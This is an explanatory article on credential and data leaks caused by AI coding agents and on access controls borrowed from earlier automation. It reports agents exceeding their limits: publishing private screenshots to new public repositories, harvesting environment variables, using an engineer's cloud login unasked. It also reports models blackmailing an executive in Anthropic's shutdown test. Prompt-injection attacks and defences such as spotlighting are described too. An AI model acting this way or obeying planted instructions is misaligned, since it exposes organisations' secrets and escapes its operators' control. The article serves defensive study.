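Data can also be kept past its stated retention period. Providers keep some material longer to investigate misuse, and in 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as evidence in a copyright case. Deleting a chat doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it.

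### Permissions with passwords in them

One kind of copy on the developer's own laptop has repeatedly become public. Before Claude Code runs a command for the first time, it asks the user for permission. The user can approve the command once or choose not to be asked again. According to Lakera, a security company, if the user chooses the second option, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project's folder.

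The entries accumulate without anyone looking at them. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (jimchristian-net.pages.dev, 2026) is a user's account of opening a settings file to correct an unrelated entry and finding 37 credentials in plain text.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro published the results of a search of public GitHub for copies of this file. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122, or about 1.1%, held at least one secret. Apiiro then looked at older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and agent transcripts that people had stored in their repositories. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the count for older versions and the overall total.

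| Where the secrets were | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions | 734 |
| Shared settings files and transcripts | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives the first figure as 1,122 secrets, but 1,122 is the number of files. The other 1,160 secrets, nearly half of the total, would remain public if every owner only deleted the current copy of the local file.

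More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The most serious included the owner password of a medical records database and a database vendor's own administrator key. Half of the affected repositories had contained the secret for at least 217 days.

Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, although one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Some of the other secrets have probably expired or never protected anything important. Cornelißen reports that both secret scanners Apiiro tried missed 215 of the 1,122 files.

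The risk grows with use. About one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. A developer who has approved hundreds of commands over a year of working with the agent is therefore much more likely to have a secret in their file than someone who first tried it last week.

### How a local file became public

Claude Code's developers meant the file to stay on one machine. When the agent creates the file in a repository, it configures Git, which tracks versions of the code, to ignore the file on that computer. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, concluded that people must have created the published files by hand and checked them in.

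Cornelißen lists several ways this protection can fail. Someone might turn the folder into a repository only later, or copy the project to a second computer that lacks the ignore list. If someone has already committed the file, Git keeps tracking it regardless of the ignore list, so each newly approved command goes into the next commit.

Apiiro also traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that 539 had a commit that changed the file and listed Claude as co-author. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. The co-author credit is good evidence that the agent was involved, but a person may have told it to commit everything in the folder.

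Newer models don't solve the problem, because the software around the model saves the command. Apiiro reproduced the problem with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote full commands to a project file by default.

A user had reported the behaviour in August 2025, and a bot closed the report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. After Apiiro's publication, Cherny said Anthropic was looking into prevention, including basic scanning for secrets. He also recommended auto mode, in which users don't maintain lists of permitted commands. A reader pointed out that auto mode can still prompt the user about a sensitive command and save the answer, and Cherny replied "good catch".

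The same file has turned up in published software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes Lakera's scan of roughly 46,500 JavaScript packages on npm. Lakera found the file in 428 of them, and 33 of the files contained live credentials, or about one in 13. That rate is much higher than Apiiro's one in 93, but the two companies may have defined a credential differently, and 33 files are too few for a precise rate. People who publish packages may also use the agent more and have longer files.

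### Notes that the agent reads again

A secret in an agent's notes can spread further than one in a settings file, because the agent loads the notes in every session. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Radware's researchers repeatedly saw a note on fixing an invalid API key.

A person or an agent could easily write such a note. The first attempt fails because the settings contain a placeholder, the second works with a real key, and the note records the difference so that nobody has to solve the problem again. From then on, each session sends the key to the model provider, even when the task doesn't need it. A 30-day retention period does little to limit how long the provider holds the key if it is sent again every day.

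### Screenshots in public repositories

Agents also leak information through what they post. Reviewers of a change to a web page usually want to see how it looked before and after, so developers ask agents to add screenshots to the pull request. People could add them in a browser, but The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that GitHub's command-line tool, which agents use, handled only text until 1 September. Developers had been asking GitHub for image support since 2020.

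Reviewers saw broken images in the pull request when the screenshots were stored in the private repository, so some agents created a public repository for them and linked to them there.

*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September, reports more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. Some showed customers' billing records and unannounced features. Images from one financial firm showed the console for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

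Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model. It asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private and that reviewers couldn't see images stored there. It also had to keep extra files out of the project. The agent created a new public repository, which met both requirements. It did not list keeping the pictures private as a requirement, although a human colleague would probably have assumed it.

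In 93% of the cases, the images were in repositories under an employee's own username. A security team that watches only the company's GitHub organisation would miss them, and the company can't delete them itself. If the employee has left, the company may have to ask them for help.

About a third of the organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for review. In some large companies, the agent had found the tool by itself. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the practice became standard at one software vendor. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions for later tasks. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features still months from release.

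GitHub's command-line tool can now attach images, so agents no longer need the workaround. But an agent that loads an old skill may still use the workaround, and the new feature doesn't affect images that are already public.

Glow sells software that it says can prevent such actions. The lab test makes the explanation convincing, but nobody else can check the total because Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the images. It also hasn't said whether any outsider downloaded them.

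Agents can also copy sensitive text from images into what they write. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems on screenshots, documents and forms that contained sensitive text. The systems had to take notes or pass information to someone outside, and their output included some of the sensitive text.

### How often this happens, and whether people do better

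Nobody can calculate from these reports how often ordinary use leaks something. The calculation would be simple:

leak rate = sessions that leaked something sensitive ÷ sessions that handled something sensitive

Glow counted images and organisations, but not the review sessions in which agents handled screenshots safely, so its 13,000 images could come from a large or tiny share of sessions involving screenshots. Apiiro's 1.1% is a share of settings files that were already public. Including developers who never published the file would lower the rate, but the figure also leaves out passwords in private repositories.

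Comparing agents with people is harder still. People pasted passwords into tickets and posted screenshots in the wrong place long before they had agents. GitGuardian's 2026 report has the most useful figures. It found that about 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall.

Agents may cause part of that difference, but people who use Claude Code may also work on different projects. A new prototype that connects to several outside services needs more keys than a ten-year-old library, and its author may be less experienced. The figures also cover only commits, not comments, screenshots or anything sent to a model provider. A fair test would give the same tasks and the same secrets to developers with and without an agent, and count what each group exposed.

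Like GitGuardian, Apiiro, Glow, Lakera and Radware sell security products, so they have little reason to publish a search that found few leaks. Apiiro's count is the easiest of these to check because anyone can search GitHub for a known filename.

### Assistants that use what they find

In the cases so far, the agent mostly copied information it came across while doing its job, but sometimes an agent goes looking for more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant on a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The article also describes an assistant reading entire configuration files over ten sessions and admitting that it had exposed production passwords and HR tokens.

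Such an admission is weak evidence without logs, because a model can give a fluent but wrong account of its own actions. The mechanism is familiar from build logs, though, and a laptop doesn't usually mask the output. The assistant needed only one value but used its excess access to take them all.

An agent can also use a login that nobody gave it. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer who was working on a design with an agent on a work laptop. When the agent needed details of the company's Amazon cloud environment, it used the engineer's existing login to Amazon's command-line tool. The story comes from an early customer of HYPR, which sells a product for this problem.

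Whether the agent did anything wrong is debatable. The engineer might have approved if asked, and looking up a few settings is harmless. But the engineer had signed in for their own work, and nobody had decided what the agent could do with the same login. The agent could do whatever that login allowed, which might have included deleting a server.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show that in tests its models have sometimes used credentials from outside their task, and that the latest models do this much less than some earlier ones.

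Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models would do with sensitive information when it served their own goals. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional business. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. In another scenario, some models sent confidential technical designs to a competitor.

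The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no case in real use. Anthropic has since reported that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards avoided blackmail in this test. But the scenario has been public for more than a year, and later models may have learned to recognise it. Their perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence of what they would do with an awkward email in a real company's records.

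## How companies limited earlier automation

An AI agent that uses an engineer's cloud login poses a problem companies have faced before with third-party apps, build systems, enterprise search and software robots. Companies gave these programs access to their code, servers and files, and some could reach more than any single employee. Companies tightened their control over each kind, often after a theft.

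### Apps that hold their customers' tokens

Heroku runs web applications for other companies. Customers could connect it to GitHub so that it fetched and deployed their newest code. They approved this once through OAuth, and Heroku kept the OAuth tokens in a database. Apps like this usually asked for permission that covered every private repository the user could reach, even if the app needed only one.

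According to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review*, an attacker copied that database on 7 April 2022 and began using the tokens the next day. The attacker also had tokens from Travis CI, the build service whose public logs had leaked so many credentials. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the attacker listed most affected users' organisations, chose the interesting ones, listed their private repositories and copied some of them. Dozens of organisations had private code stolen.

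One of them was npm, GitHub's JavaScript package catalogue. GitHub believes the attacker found an Amazon cloud key in npm's private code and used it to enter npm's production systems. GitHub noticed that intrusion on 12 April and discovered the wider campaign while investigating it. According to its *npm security update* (2022), GitHub had finished notifying the affected npm users by 2 June, about seven weeks later.

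The second case involved an AI product, although nobody had to trick the AI. The Hacker News (2025) describes Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, as an AI chat agent. Companies typically connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The Record reports that an attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and set up workflows. The attacker also got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered the GitHub account or why the tokens were in that environment.

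Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker stole data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data, including support cases, and searched it for passwords, Amazon keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases contain secrets for the same reason bug reports do. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the attacker might have reached.

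At first the theft seemed to affect only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Elastic, the search software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but one mailbox was exposed, which a check of Salesforce alone would have missed.

### Narrower permissions, approval and revocation

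After thefts of GitHub tokens, Heroku and the build service CircleCI both considered GitHub Apps, a newer way for services to connect to GitHub. A GitHub App works only on the repositories that an owner selects. It has separate permissions for reading code, changing it and other actions, and its access tokens for a customer's repositories expire after an hour. But someone who steals the private key that the vendor uses to create those tokens can create new ones for every customer until the vendor replaces the key.

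Heroku also wanted to explore tying each token to a certificate on the computer that uses it. A stolen token would then work on another computer only if the thief also took the certificate's private key.

Many companies require an administrator to approve an app before employees can connect it. This keeps out unknown apps and gives the company a list of connected ones. Requiring approval would probably not have prevented either theft, because Heroku, Travis CI and Drift were established products with an ordinary business purpose. An administrator can see which permissions an app requests but not how the vendor stores the tokens.

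GitHub advises customers to review their connected apps periodically and remove those they no longer need. An app that a team tried for a week in January and no longer uses can still expose the team's code in April.

Revocation cancels a token before it expires. Heroku revoked all the tokens for its GitHub connection on 15 April 2022, and Salesloft and Salesforce did the same for Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August 2025. Revoking every token also disconnects customers the attacker never touched. Heroku acknowledged that cutting off GitHub had affected its customers, who relied on the connection to deploy their software.

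### CircleCI and the cost of stored secrets

A build service can be a more valuable target than an app like Drift, because its customers give it the logins for nearly every system they deploy to. On 16 December 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software missed it. CircleCI found that the malware had stolen a session cookie, the data that keeps a browser signed in. The attacker could then act as the engineer without a password or a second factor.

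The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems. On 22 December the attacker used that authority to copy customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the attacker took the encryption keys from a running program.

A customer reported suspicious GitHub activity on 29 December, and on 4 January CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored there. CircleCI could not tell which secrets the attacker had used, because their use would appear only in other systems' logs. Fewer than five customers had reported such use when CircleCI published its incident report.

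The clean-up was much larger than the known harm. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records a repair time of 673 hours, or about four weeks, for one shared hosting platform whose users deployed their software through CircleCI.

In all three thefts, the tokens stayed valid for more than a week after the attacker took them.

| Stolen tokens | Theft | Revoked or replaced | Days in between |
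|---|---|---|---|
| Heroku's GitHub tokens | 7 April 2022 | 15 April 2022 | 8 |
| CircleCI's GitHub tokens | 22 December 2022 | By 7 January 2023 | 16 |
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | By 8 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | At least 12 |

The attacker who breached Heroku didn't start using the stolen tokens until the next day, so tokens that expired within an hour would have been much less useful. But expiry works only if the thief can't renew the token. In the Drift breach, the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, which software uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

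### A credential for one job

CircleCI advised its customers to stop storing long-lived credentials wherever they could and use OpenID Connect (OIDC) instead. With OIDC, a pipeline proves which job it is running and receives a temporary credential for it. Suppose the invoicing company deploys from GitHub to a cloud provider. The exchange has four steps:

1. An administrator creates a role in the company's cloud account that can deploy the invoice service. A rule on the role accepts only jobs from the invoice repository that run in the environment called "production".
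2. When a deployment starts, the job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub fills in the repository, branch, workflow and environment, and signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. The job sends the identity token to the cloud provider. The provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the administrator's rule.
4. If everything matches, the provider returns a temporary credential for the role, and the job uses it to deploy.

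A company that uses OpenID Connect no longer has to keep a cloud password on GitHub, so an attacker who copies the stored secrets won't find one. The sample identity token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* documentation expires five minutes after GitHub issues it.

GitHub describes the cloud credential as valid for a single job, but its lifetime also depends on the cloud provider's settings. A sample log entry in Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) shows a request to Amazon for a credential that lasts one hour. If the job finishes in five minutes, a thief who copied that credential could have another 55 minutes to use it.

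Package catalogues have adopted the same method under the name trusted publishing. GitHub lists npm, Python's PyPI and several others that support it. CircleCI customers could not use it for npm until April 2026, more than three years after the breach. When GitHub announced this support, it called removing long-lived credentials from pipelines the "number one thing" companies can do to disrupt such attacks.

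### When the rule trusts too much

OIDC replaces a secret that someone might steal with a rule that someone might write badly. For a cloud role, the rule should require three things:

access = valid signature **and** expected audience **and** expected subject

The audience is the service the identity token is meant for. The subject identifies the job, usually by its repository and its branch or environment. If the administrator forgets to check the subject, any repository on GitHub can use the role, including one created by an attacker. GitHub signs the attacker's token too, because the token accurately describes the attacker's job.

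Datadog searched public workflow files and found the names of more than 500 Amazon roles in over 275 accounts. It tried to use each role from an unrelated repository and succeeded with some of them, but didn't say how many. The instructions from GitHub and Amazon were correct, but some unofficial guides left out the check on which repository is using the role.

One of the roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service. Its administrators had included checks on both the subject and the audience in their configuration file, but had given them the same label. The software that read the file kept only the second check and dropped the subject check without an error message. Datadog could then read private code in a backup, and could have changed it. The government team fixed the rule within 26 hours of the report and found no sign of exploitation in its audit logs.

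Since June 2025 Amazon has refused to create roles with this flaw. Older roles still have it unless somebody has corrected them.

Even a correct rule can't detect that an attacker has taken over a trusted job. In May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* explains that the attacker first poisoned a shared cache, exploiting the same weakness that had put Cline's publishing tokens at risk. When the real publishing workflow used the cache, the attacker's code took the identity token from the runner's memory. The npm catalogue then accepted the malicious packages as TanStack's own.

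TanStack had no stored publishing password to steal, and the attacker did not change the publishing workflow. According to InfoQ (2026), developers complained that a compromised workflow can create publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository. TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers and has since cleared its caches and added stricter controls on publishing.

### Protected environments and official guidance

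A protected environment sets conditions that a job must meet before it can deploy. The invoicing company could require a named colleague's approval for each production deployment and accept only code from the main branch. The identity token can include the environment's name, so the cloud provider can refuse jobs that haven't met those conditions.

An attack on Red Hat's npm packages in June 2026 showed why the rule needs this extra detail. The attacker used a maintainer's account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches and published more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, npm trusted a workflow with the right filename on any branch. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but this didn't help because the attacker never touched it. A rule tied to a protected environment would probably have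 stopped the attack, unless the stolen account could also approve the deployment.

Approvers can miss problems. Someone who approves ten routine deployments a day may stop reading the requests, and a short description of a release seldom shows everything the code will do.

American government agencies had recommended most of these controls by early 2024. In *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advise companies to avoid, where possible, long-term credentials that programs use to connect to each other. They also recommend separate network zones, signed pipeline settings, and an audit log of who committed, reviewed and deployed each change.

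*Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends two ways for code platforms to handle pull requests from outsiders to public projects. The platform can either run them without network access, special privileges or secrets, or hold them until a maintainer approves the run. The second option is weaker because it helps only if the maintainer reads the change first.

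NIST also wants companies to record how they built each release, and to create that record with a process that is more trusted than the build itself. Otherwise an attacker who controls the build can also falsify its record. The same reasoning applies to the pipeline logs that attackers deleted in the 2026 campaigns against GitHub users.

NIST accepts that a company can't introduce all of this at once without major disruption and cost. That may be why so many old tokens and permissive rules remain in use alongside the newer controls.

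### Search that respects permissions

Enterprise search had to solve another problem that assistants now have. A search engine for a whole company needs to read nearly every document to build its index, but each employee should see only some of the results. Developers solved this by filtering the results for each user:

results = documents that match the query ∩ documents the user may open

A search engine can store a copy of each document's permissions in its index or check them in the original system during each search. Using the stored copy is faster, but it can be out of date. If a manager removes someone's access at noon and the index updates at midnight, that person might still see the document's title and a few lines of text that afternoon. Checking the original system avoids relying on an outdated copy but slows down every search.

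This filtering prevents the search engine from becoming a way around permissions, but it assumes that the permissions are right. Suppose a manager at the invoicing company once shared a folder with all staff so that two colleagues could open it, and later added a spreadsheet of salaries. An employee who searches for "salary" will find it, and the filter has worked correctly. In the notation of sets:

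overshared documents = documents the user may open − documents the user was meant to open

The filter has access only to the first of these two sets. The second depends on what the owner intended, which the system may never have recorded.

Microsoft's customers ran into this problem on a large scale with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's email, chats and files. It searches with the permissions of the person asking. Many of the files are in SharePoint, where site owners can give access to a built-in group called "Everyone except external users". A general question to Copilot could therefore bring up a file from another department's site.

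Microsoft responded with several tools for administrators, which differ in whether they change access or only make files harder to find.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports and access reviews | Identify widely shared sites and ask their owners to check who has access | Owners may not know what is on a site, or may approve everything |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of up to 100 approved sites | Users can still find files they have recently opened or received directly |
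| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a chosen site from company-wide search and Copilot | Anyone with permission can still open the files, and some recently used ones still appear |
| Restricted access control | Blocks everyone outside a chosen group, even if someone shared a file with them | Everyone in the group can still see the whole site |

Microsoft presents Restricted SharePoint Search as a temporary measure that hides sites from Copilot while a company repairs their permissions. This makes Copilot less useful, since it can't draw on the hidden sites even for employees who need them.

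Engineering records are harder to sort this way than office files. An administrator can guess from its name that a site called "Payroll" is sensitive, but a tracker with 50,000 work items may have one set of permissions for a whole project, even if only a few of the items describe an unfixed security flaw.

### Software robots and forgotten accounts

A software robot does repetitive office work by operating other programs, often through the same screens an employee would use. One at the invoicing company might open emailed invoices every night and enter the amounts in the accounting system. It needs a login, and companies in a hurry often let a robot use an employee's account or have several robots share one account.

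Mistakes were hard to trace when robots shared an account. If five robots used one account and a payment went to the wrong supplier, the accounting log would not show which robot had entered it. Switching off the account would stop all five. Companies therefore began to give each robot its own identity, with permission for its own task.

They also moved passwords out of the robots' scripts into a credential vault, a program that stores secrets and gives them to approved software when it runs. A company can then change a password in one place and see which robot requested it. The vault doesn't protect a password once a robot has it. Encryption had the same limit at CircleCI, where the attacker took keys from a program that was using them.

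The theft from Heroku began with a neglected secret of this kind. The attacker entered Heroku's systems with a token for a machine account (another name for a service account). Heroku concluded that the attacker had got the token from an archived private repository, reached through an outside company's integration that Heroku could not identify. Archiving a repository makes it read-only but doesn't cancel any credentials stored there.

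One forgotten token gave the attacker access to the database that held Heroku customers' tokens, and those tokens gave access to the customers' private code. If the attacker got the Amazon key in npm's code through Heroku rather than Travis CI, the forgotten token also led to npm's production systems. An inventory of Heroku's machine accounts would have listed only the forgotten token's access to the database.

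A service account's named owner is supposed to keep it from being neglected. The owner confirms every few months that the company still needs the account, reduces its permissions when the task changes, and closes it when the task ends. The intruder who breached Cloudflare in 2023 used a service account that staff had wrongly believed was unused, an error an owner could have caught. But owners change jobs, and unless someone transfers the responsibility, nobody looks after the account even though it still has an owner listed.

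### Keeping the author and the approver apart

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that one person or account can't complete it alone. In accounting, the employee who adds a new supplier shouldn't also approve payments to that supplier. For software, NSA and CISA advise having a second developer review and approve every change, which makes it much less likely that an attacker could insert malicious code with one stolen login.

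NIST adds that developers who can approve merges must not approve their own merges. NSA and CISA go further and separate writing code from running the build system. Developers who submit source code don't need write access to the build environment, and build engineers don't need write access to the source code.

For a robot, this means that an account that writes a change should never be able to approve it. The difficulty is that the rule compares accounts, while the protection depends on who controls them. If a developer runs a robot that submits code and then approves its changes personally, the log shows two accounts but only one person has made a decision. A proper check has to compare the people responsible:

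controller of the author's account ≠ controller of the approver's account

The division of duties has well-known gaps even without robots. Two colleagues can approve each other's work without reading it, and administrators can often override the rule in an emergency. If only one person on a small team understands the payment code, a second approval is partly a formality, though a thief with one stolen login would still have to obtain it.

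### What carries over to assistants

A separate identity is at least as useful for an assistant as for a robot. It lets the company disable one assistant without interrupting a person's work, and it makes the assistant's actions visible in the logs. However, knowing which assistant acted is less help in finding out why. An engineer could trace a robot's strange behavior to a line in its script, but an assistant may approve a bad change because of a sentence in a pull request that someone has since edited. The company therefore needs to keep the text the assistant read as well as a record of its actions, and that text may be confidential.

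Token expiry is also useful for AI assistants. Companies have a new reason to insist on it, because a vendor that hosts assistants for many customers may hold tokens for those customers' trackers and code, as Heroku and Drift did. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with stolen copies. They offer little protection against planted instructions, because the assistant follows those while its login is still valid, as in Manifold's demonstration.

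Separation of duties carries over too, provided that the two sides are really independent. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gets a bad change from the author's side, and *q* the chance that the reviewer then lets it through:

chance that the attack succeeds = *p* × *q*

If both are 1%, the attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. But if two agents use the same model and read the same planted text, whatever misled the first could well mislead the second. If that raises *q* to 50%, the attack succeeds once in 200 attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second agent under a different account may add much less protection than a second person.

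The old controls also depended on the usually unwritten assumption that a program does only what its code tells it to. For example, a robot that enters invoices might have an account that can also issue refunds. That is poor practice, but the extra permission goes unused as long as the script has no refund step. To use it, an attacker would have to steal the login, change the script or find a flaw in it.

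what the robot does = account permissions ∩ steps in its code

An assistant chooses its next action partly based on what it reads, instead of following a fixed list of steps as earlier automation did. A customer's email could therefore lead it to take any action available to it.

The assumption was never fully true for older programs either, as Hardy's compiler and TanStack's publishing workflow show, but engineers could find and repair the specific flaw in each. They can't yet do the same for a language model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, so testing an assistant on a hundred ordinary invoices does little to predict what it will do with a malicious one.

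Monitoring becomes harder for the same reason. If a robot reads about 30 invoices every night, an alert set at 300 will catch a thief using its login and rarely raise a false alarm. A developer's assistant might read five work items on Monday and 2,000 on Tuesday because someone asked for a summary of the year's bugs. An alert strict enough to catch Drift's attacker could also stop that work.

A company that replaces its invoice robot with an assistant may want to reuse the robot's account because it already works and has passed an audit. The company should first remove the account's permission to issue refunds, because the auditors assessed the account together with a script that never issued them.

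## Limits on an assistant's access and what each leaves open

If a company removes the invoice assistant's permission to issue refunds, the accounting system will refuse any refund the assistant requests, whatever a customer's email says. Companies can also control what text reaches an assistant, what it sends out and which steps it may combine. Manifold's attack on the Azure DevOps connector is a good test of these controls. In that attack, a pull request made a reviewer's assistant act against another team's payments project.

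### Narrower logins and fewer tools

If the assistant's login had been limited to the project under review, Azure DevOps would have rejected its requests to the payments project, even if nobody had recognised the attack.

The NSA's *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026), a sheet on MCP from May, warns that users of GitHub's connector give it blanket access to act for them, which can let its tools read and write in all their repositories, private and public. Invariant Labs used such access to get private content into a public project. GitHub (2026) has since made the connector hide tools that the token's permissions don't cover, so a narrower token also gives the assistant fewer tools.

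Companies can also directly limit which tools an assistant loads. A sample configuration from GitHub (2025) loads just two, one for reading files and one for reading issues. Microsoft's sample for Azure DevOps loads the tool groups for repositories, wiki pages and work items. The table shows which steps of Manifold's attack would still be possible under different settings.

| Setting | Approve the change | Start the payments pipeline | Read the payments wiki | Post a comment |
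|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools (the default) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repository, wiki and work item tools | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| All tools, read-only | No | No | Yes | No |
| All tools, with a login for one project | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Microsoft's sample would have prevented the pipeline run but not the theft. Read-only mode would have prevented the theft, unless the assistant had another way to send text out, such as a web browser. Read-only mode would also have kept the assistant from useful work such as updating a ticket.

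Both Azure DevOps settings are lines in the developer's own configuration file, so a developer who wants more tools can delete them. The login's permissions are harder to bypass, but they still allow the approval. Restricting tools left the same gap in Isbarov and colleagues' pipeline tests.

### Records the assistant may not read

Project boundaries don't always match how sensitive the records are. The invoicing company might have 50 open bugs in one project, two of which describe ways into customers' accounts. To keep such items away from assistants, an administrator can use a data security policy to stop Atlassian's connector from reading Jira and Confluence content across the organisation, on one site, in chosen places or at a given classification level. The developer can still open the two bugs in a browser, but an assistant using the developer's login can't open them or find them in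 searches.

This is one of the few controls that deal with the insider's question, "which security bugs are still open?", without changing anyone's permissions. It helps less with harmless-looking records that reveal something in combination. In the payments database example, blocking the ticket about "svc-recon" would have broken the chain, but somebody would first have had to recognize the ticket as sensitive.

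The policy applies to OAuth logins but not to API tokens, which leaves a large gap. An organisation that turned on token login to get the Bitbucket tools may therefore have made it possible to bypass its classification policy. The policy also covers only Atlassian's own connector, so third-party connectors can still read the blocked items.

Even with everything blocked, an assistant may be able to list Confluence spaces and create new ones. A space's name alone can reveal a secret, such as a planned acquisition. When an assistant requests a blocked bug, Jira returns an error stating that the bug doesn't exist or that the user lacks permission. A developer might believe this and report the bug again, perhaps in a project that the policy doesn't cover.

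Classification levels, like redaction, require Atlassian's Guard Premium plan. Someone also has to classify the items, which is a lot of work in a tracker with 50,000 of them.

### Removing text before the model reads it

GitHub's connector removes some kinds of hidden text by default. GitHub says it deletes invisible characters, strips unsafe HTML and removes text at the start of a code block if a web page wouldn't display it. The best evidence for this approach comes from Nakibly and Babo, who replayed 43 real attacks and found that no model followed any of them after they removed the HTML comments.

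Removing hidden text takes almost nothing away from human readers, who couldn't see it anyway, but it can break automation in projects whose agents coordinate through hidden comments. It also doesn't remove requests written in visible text.

GitHub can also filter text by its author. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* describes a setting, lockdown mode, that shows an assistant only what people with permission to push code have written in a public repository. It doesn't affect private repositories. A flaw in lockdown mode came to light in 2026. When several people used one copy of the connector over the web, it ran everyone's lockdown queries with the first user's credentials, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*.

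GitHub Agentic Workflows, the feature that the GitLost attack exploited, has a finer filter called integrity filtering, which lets the owner of a workflow choose how much an agent sees.

| Setting | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | The above, and anything by the project's owners, members and collaborators |
| Unapproved | The above, and anything by other contributors, including first-time ones |
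| None | Everything except the work of blocked users |

Public repositories get the "approved" setting by default. Private repositories get no filter by default, and choosing "approved" for them would change nothing because GitHub counts everything in a private repository as approved. GitHub therefore gives a contractor's pull request, or anything posted from a stolen employee account, the same trust as content from the head of engineering.

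The filter also checks which account posted the text, not who wrote it. If a trusted bot copies customers' complaints into issues, the filter treats the complaints as trusted. A maintainer can let a stranger's issue through by adding a label, as long as agents can't add that label. Triage agents are the hardest to protect because their job is to read what strangers write.

### Marking text as data

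Spotlighting leaves untrusted text in place but changes its appearance, so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions:

- Delimiting puts a special mark before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space, so "open the log" becomes "open^the^log".
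- Encoding rewrites all the text in a scheme such as base64, which capable models can read.

In each version, the standing instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything inside it.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to ignore the task and answer with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, obeyed in more than half of its summaries. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse but had little effect on GPT-4's performance.

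Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the attack was simple. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the delimiters could insert delimiters of their own. They also noted that datamarking may not suit code, which is a problem for an assistant that reviews pull requests.

Google's Gemini team later tested a version of this defence that inserted a marker every eight characters into emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking the attacker's trigger phrases into unfamiliar pieces. This is a reason to doubt the defence, because the model was mostly failing to recognise the attack rather than treating the email as data. The team expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

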